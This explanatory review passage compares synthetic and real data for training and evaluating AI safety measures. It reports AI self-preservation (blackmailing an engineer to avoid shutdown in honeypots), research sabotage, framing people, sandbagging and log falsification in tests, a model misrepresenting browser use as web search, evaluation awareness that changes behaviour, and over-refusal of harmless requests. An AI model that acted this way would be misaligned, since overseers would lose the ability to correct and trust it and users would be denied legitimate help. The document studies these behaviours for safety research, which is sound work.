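Image researchers have tested selection against generation more directly. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) points out that earlier work had often compared synthetic images made for a particular task with real images collected for no particular task. That comparison can't show whether the synthetic images helped because they were synthetic or because they suited the task. To separate the two explanations, the researchers either generated images for the task with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, or searched for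 suitable real ones in LAION-2B, the huge collection the generator had been trained on. The real images trained better classifiers.

Image generators have improved greatly since then, but their images still differ from real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used four recent systems, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, to generate images from descriptions of real photographs. A neural network could easily tell the generated images from real ones, even when people could not. A developer who tested only on synthetic images could therefore miss poor performance on real ones, although in these experiments the error on synthetic images roughly indicated the error on real images.

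In both studies the images suited a task, but nobody chose them because a particular model had failed on them. The 2024 study also assumed that the collection contained the images the task needed. A generator can only approximate the images it learned from, so retrieving those images makes sense when they exist. But a developer can't retrieve examples of a failure that has never appeared in the logs.

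### Guardrail classifiers in 2026

Developers of guardrail classifiers, which check the inputs or outputs of other models, now rely heavily on generated examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI, describes a classifier built from about 1.26 million prompts, some of which the company set aside for evaluation and testing. The company wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and generated examples for each subcategory. For every harmful subcategory, it also generated harmless prompts on the same topic in similar vocabulary, so that the classifier couldn't rely on alarming words alone. Freely generated prompts tend to be too clean and too alike, so the company modelled the style of its prompts on real collections.

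The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks. That was higher than that of any other open guardrail the company tested, including some trained mainly on collected prompts and some with up to 27 billion parameters. So a classifier trained largely on generated prompts can do very well. But the classifiers also differed in their starting models, training set sizes and definitions of harm, so we can't conclude that the same classifier would have done worse with collected prompts.

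*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a Polish classifier trained partly on generated examples. Most of the collected training data consisted of statements, including large amounts of hate speech, while most of the 520 prompts in the Gadzi Język benchmark were written as commands, such as "Devise a strategy". To improve their results on the benchmark, the researchers added 1,294 synthetic commands about crime, sex and self-harm, which made up about 5% of the final training set. The generator's safety filter blocked about 90% of their requests for prompts about self-harm, so they fell back on combining phrases from templates.

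They credit the synthetic commands, together with an adjustment to the classifier's probabilities, with closing the gap on Gadzi Język. But they designed the commands to resemble that benchmark and also used it to choose their best model. The benchmark was also easy to exploit, because about 97% of its prompts concern crime. A classifier that labelled every prompt as crime and nothing else would score 0.910 on one of the main measures.

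Górski and colleagues report these problems and also compare their classifier with Sójka, a rival trained on about 6,900 texts that volunteers had labelled. Each classifier did better on two of four other public collections. The matched style may have helped with one kind of prompt, but there was no general advantage.

Generated inputs can also find more failures than human-written ones, but this doesn't show that they train better models. *NodeSyn* (2026) describes a method for generating increasingly complex questions about self-harm. Three guardrail models flagged responses to these questions more often than responses to questions written by people. Nobody then trained a model on each set and compared the results.

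### Selecting inputs first, then generating more

A developer can combine the two sources by selecting informative inputs and generating new ones from them. Hassan and colleagues did this for their classifier of sensitive messages, using a language model to write variations of Reddit posts for which the classifier's predictions were uncertain. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys active learning methods based on language models.

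Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025), in *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, come closest to measuring what selection and generation each contribute. They trained image classifiers on gradually increasing numbers of labelled images, chosen either at random or with BADGE, a method that favours images likely to change the model a lot and different from one another. In some versions, a program then searched slightly altered copies of each labelled image for up to ten that the classifier got wrong. The copies kept the original's label, so the versions with and without generation used the same number of human labels.

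The scores below summarise accuracy over the whole labelling process, averaged over three image collections. A score of 1 would be perfect.

| Selection method | Selected images only | Altered copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.633 | 0.664 |
| BADGE | 0.642 | 0.679 |

Selection alone added about 0.009 and generation alone about 0.031. Together they added 0.046, slightly more than the sum. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three collections, random selection with altered copies did best, so better selection didn't always help once the program was generating copies.

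The altered copies needed no new labels, but they needed more computing. Spiegelman and colleagues used a verifier, a program that can either prove that no small change to an image would alter the classifier's answer or find a change that does. This takes much longer than an ordinary attack. Copying the label is safe only because the changes are tiny. A small change to a prompt can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one, so a developer working with text would have to recheck many of the labels.

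In physics, a simulator can supply a correct label for any input. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) trained networks to predict how a simple fluid would behave, comparing two methods with 600 simulations each. The first added random disturbances to 60% of the training inputs. The second repeatedly attacked the network and generated new inputs around the weaknesses it found, while keeping a share of smooth, undisturbed inputs in every round. The sum of the network's error on ordinary inputs and its error under attack was 8.49% with random disturbances and 3.42% with targeted ones. Targeting also gave the lower error on ordinary inputs, 1.69% compared with 3.97%.

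This is encouraging, but the two versions differed in more than the number of simulations. The targeted version trained for 200 passes through its first data, then for 100 more after each of about 28 updates, which each added 20 new simulations. The other version apparently trained for only 200 passes, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The targeted version also had an advantage because the final attacks came from the same kind of search that had chosen its training inputs.

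*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of generating training data for a small model. One method generated all the data in advance, while the other repeatedly used the small model to choose which examples to generate from. The second method improved the model more with the same amount of data. Simple selection rules from active learning worked better than more elaborate judgments by a language model. This supports using the current model to choose the examples to generate from, but both methods trained on synthetic data, and neither was compared with training on labelled inputs from real use.

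### The missing trial

We found no trial that directly compares screened inputs from real use with generated failures at equal cost, either for current language models or for guardrail classifiers, though a company may have run one privately. In a simple version, a developer could train two copies of the same classifier, spending $20,000 on selecting and labelling production prompts for the first and the same amount on generating and checking failures for the second. A third copy could learn from failures generated from selected prompts, with the same budget split between selection and generation.

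Testing would be the expensive part. If one copy fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts and another on 1 in 20,000, the developer would need roughly 470,000 randomly chosen, labeled prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. At Redwood's 33 cents each, the labels would cost more than $150,000, even if every copy were tested on the same prompts.

The developer could save money by testing likely failures more often and weighting the results, as Uesato and colleagues did with simulated agents. But if the developer uses the same screen to choose the first copy's training data and to find likely failures for the test, the data and the test will tend to miss the same prompts, and the test could make the first copy look safer than it is.

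## Do models learn the intended behaviour or learn to recognise artificial inputs?

Generated training inputs can mislead a developer if they share features that real inputs lack, such as a tidy layout, a phrase that the language model generating them often uses, or an implausibly convenient story.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on 1,000 generated requests for dangerous instructions, each paired with a refusal, and all the requests have such a mark. The chatbot could learn to refuse all dangerous requests or only those with the mark. Both behaviours give the same loss on all 1,000 examples, so nothing in the training data favours refusing all dangerous requests, and more examples from the same generator won't help.

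A test made with the same generator won't distinguish them either. If the second chatbot complies with 0.1% of marked requests and 20% of unmarked ones, the test will show a failure rate of 0.1%, while the rate on real requests will be 20%. The chatbot only has to treat marked inputs differently for this to happen, and it doesn't need to understand what a test is.

### Three outcomes

Training on generated failures can lead to:

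- a general correction, in which the model stops failing in this way even on inputs unlike those in training;
- a narrow patch, in which it stops failing on the kind of input it trained on but still fails on related kinds;
- recognition of the test, in which it behaves well when an input looks artificial and fails as before when an input looks real.

A developer can test whether a model has learned the intended behaviour or learned to recognise artificial inputs by varying the kind of input and its appearance separately. For example, if training covered requests disguised as role play, a new kind of input might be requests spread over a long conversation.

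| Test inputs | General correction | Narrow patch | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained kind, artificial appearance | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | Fewer failures |
| Trained kind, real appearance | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | No change |
| New kind, artificial appearance | Fewer failures | No change | Fewer failures |
| New kind, real appearance | Fewer failures | No change | No change |

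Most developers run only the first of these tests, which can't distinguish the outcomes. Models can also show a mixture of outcomes, and a model that recognises only one generator's style may fail on new kinds of artificial input too. The best evidence of recognition is therefore a change in behaviour when only the appearance of the request changes.

Redwood Research suspected that much of the improvement in its injury classifier came from learning to recognise artificial inputs. The failure rate on random stories didn't fall, which fits this explanation, but the test was too small to prove it. Redwood thought more rounds of training would have helped. Once a classifier blocks everything that looks like an attack, contractors can only fool it with text that looks ordinary, and training on that text should correct ordinary failures too.

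In 2024, the *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that adversarial training can leave a deliberately planted behaviour in place.

### A narrow patch at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic tested models in honeypots, which are fictional dilemmas that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often they misbehaved in honeypots involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

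Researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had not misbehaved. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They then added instructions to the prompt that led the model to discuss its values, and deleted the instructions before training on the responses. This reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%. But training on these scenarios did not improve results on a separate automated assessment, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour.

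In a quite different dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice, so the model itself had nothing to gain and no actions to take. Kutasov and colleagues needed only 3 million tokens of these conversations to match the honeypot result that had taken 28 times as much of the earlier data, and the model also did better on the wider assessment. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When they left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of 1%.

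Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a similar pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

Training on honeypots seems to have produced a narrow fix, while training on advice seems to have improved behaviour more generally. But the wider assessment also used artificial scenarios, so it can't rule out that the advice taught the model to behave well whenever it suspects a test. Superficial details did affect Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour. In one honeypot, it misbehaved more often when the AI system in the story wasn't named Claude.

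### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can look for it in the model's written reasoning, or show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. The first method may miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it, and the question in the second may lead the model to suspect a test when it otherwise would not.

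Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic called this an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites another Anthropic measurement, in which the model's stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training.

Honeypot training may have contributed to that rise, but awareness of being tested can also grow without any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studies an early version of o3, a 2025 reasoning model, during reinforcement learning meant only to improve its abilities. During this stage, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as tests in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%.

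OpenAI then compared this version with the released model, which had also had safety training. It counted "metagaming", any reasoning about grading or oversight that comes from outside the scenario's story. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and bad actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell whether this last result is a real correction or the model stopped mentioning that it recognised the test.

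To test whether recognising an evaluation changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the results quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, with little effect on other behaviour. This suggests that the tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic also offers another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, that suspicion would protect real users as well.

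The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant evaluation awareness, which the model doesn't always put into words.

### Real conversations with new answers

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, built tests from ChatGPT conversations. Their method has these steps:

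1. Choose conversations at random from recent use, and remove identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Search the answers for new kinds of failure, and use a language model to count known ones.
5. After release, make the same count on real conversations and compare.

To see whether a model could tell these tests from real use, the team gave GPT-5.2 about 300,000 real conversations, 224,000 replayed ones and several older sets of tests, and asked it which were tests. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written while producing the answers.

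| Source | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 rated replayed conversations about as realistic as real ones, and recognised the older tests almost every time. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

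The comparison may make the method look slightly better than it is, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. Before a release, a new model would be continuing an older model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in whether other models called it a test. Replacing up to nine of the latest messages didn't remove the effect. The main difference was between Claude and models from OpenAI and Google, though, so the effect may be smaller between two versions of GPT.

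Models also recognise tests less reliably on other data. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions and wrongly called them tests about half the time, so the 5% false-alarm rate for ChatGPT conversations doesn't apply to every kind of use.

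Replayed conversations also gave useful forecasts of failure rates. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure and compared them with the rates after release. They also looked back at earlier models. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts, though there were only 13 such cases. Across all 20 kinds of failure, replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was for the model using a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, which happened 21 times as often as forecast.

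### Making artificial inputs harder to recognise

A developer could use replay to find training inputs as well as to test a model. When the new model fails on a replayed message, a person can write a better answer and add the pair to the training set. The message came from a real user, so it won't have the style of generated text. For rarer failures, the developer can have a language model change one detail of a real conversation. The altered part may still be recognisable as generated, and each change makes the conversation less like anything a user has sent.

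A realism check measures whether a judge can tell artificial inputs from real ones. Williams and colleagues used one for coding agents, whose behaviour depends on the results of the commands they run. They had a language model invent those results to keep an unreleased agent away from live systems. A judge then saw the real ending of a session beside a simulated one and tried to tell which was real.

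A perfect simulation would fool the judge half of the time. The basic simulator did so only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only network services. But the judge was GPT-5.4 and the agent under test was the newer GPT-5.5, which might detect clues that the judge had missed. The team had also repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool this judge, although they strengthened the judge along the way.

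Developers often mix ordinary data into the training set, but this doesn't always make the marks of generated text less useful to the model. If all the dangerous requests are generated and all the harmless ones are real, the marks predict the right response perfectly. The mixture also needs harmless requests with these marks and dangerous requests without them.

A small number of real failures can have a large effect on training. Suppose the chatbot gives the right response a probability of 0.95 on marked requests and 0.05 on unmarked ones. If 1% of the training examples are unmarked, they account for about 37% of the total loss. Training therefore puts strong pressure on the model to correct its failures on unmarked requests, although it might just memorise those examples if there are too few.

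The developer also needs to keep an entire family of generated attacks out of training. If the attacks are split at random, the training and test inputs share the same marks, as they did in the Rainbow Teaming experiment. Anthropic's experiment is closer to a proper test, since the advice conversations looked nothing like the honeypots. As of May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues had named only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as released models trained on honeypots of this kind. That keeps the honeypots useful as an independent test for later models.

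A held-out family of inputs can still share telltale features with the training set if the same language model wrote both. The family also becomes a less independent test each time the developer adjusts training to improve results on it.

The last check uses fresh data from real use, collected after training. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures will appear only in such data, and describes using a reasoning model to find them from users' responses. OpenAI has also written adversarial tests based on failures of a model that works for long periods without supervision. It says that improving the model's results on these tests made the model behave more safely in real use, which is the evidence a developer would want that a correction is general. However, OpenAI is describing its own product, and the failures had to happen before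 anyone could turn them into tests.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also learn to treat harmless inputs as attacks because they look similar. If every training example containing the word "kill" calls for a refusal, the model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, an error developers call over-refusal.

Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people. Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. If new training makes it refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests, it will refuse about 100,000 more requests a day, a hundred times the number of dangerous ones.

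Ordinary harmless requests are a poor test of whether a model wrongly refuses requests that resemble attacks, because few of them do. If 0.5% of them resemble attacks and the model refuses 40% of those, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. The developer also needs a set of harmless requests that resemble attacks, preferably from real users.

Redwood's classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless story snippets both with and without adversarial training, so the strict threshold was the main cause. Over-refusal can fall while safety improves. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused far fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.7 and also behaved better on most alignment measures. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial data, because the models differed in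 many other ways.

Recognising tests could also cause over-refusal. If a model is especially cautious whenever it suspects a test, this would most likely hurt people whose requests look like tests, such as students with homework questions. This probably happens less often than the 5.38% figure suggests, because GPT-5.2 gave those answers when someone asked it directly about tests. It mentioned alignment tests unprompted in only 0.018% of real conversations.

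### What old logs can't contain

Real conversations lack the telltale signs of generated text, but they don't include every situation a model will face. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its replay method can't measure failures that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore still recommends adversarial tests for rare, severe failures.

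Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations more often and correcting the estimate afterwards, much as Uesato and colleagues did with simulated agents. This could help with rare failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with failures that depend on a tool that didn't exist when users wrote those conversations.

The study's logs also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and access through OpenAI's API. Outside researchers usually have no private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ask whether public conversations could replace them. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

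Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. This had worked well enough when people mostly used Claude to chat, but it didn't prepare the model to act on its own. Anthropic found the resulting misbehaviour by writing artificial scenarios.
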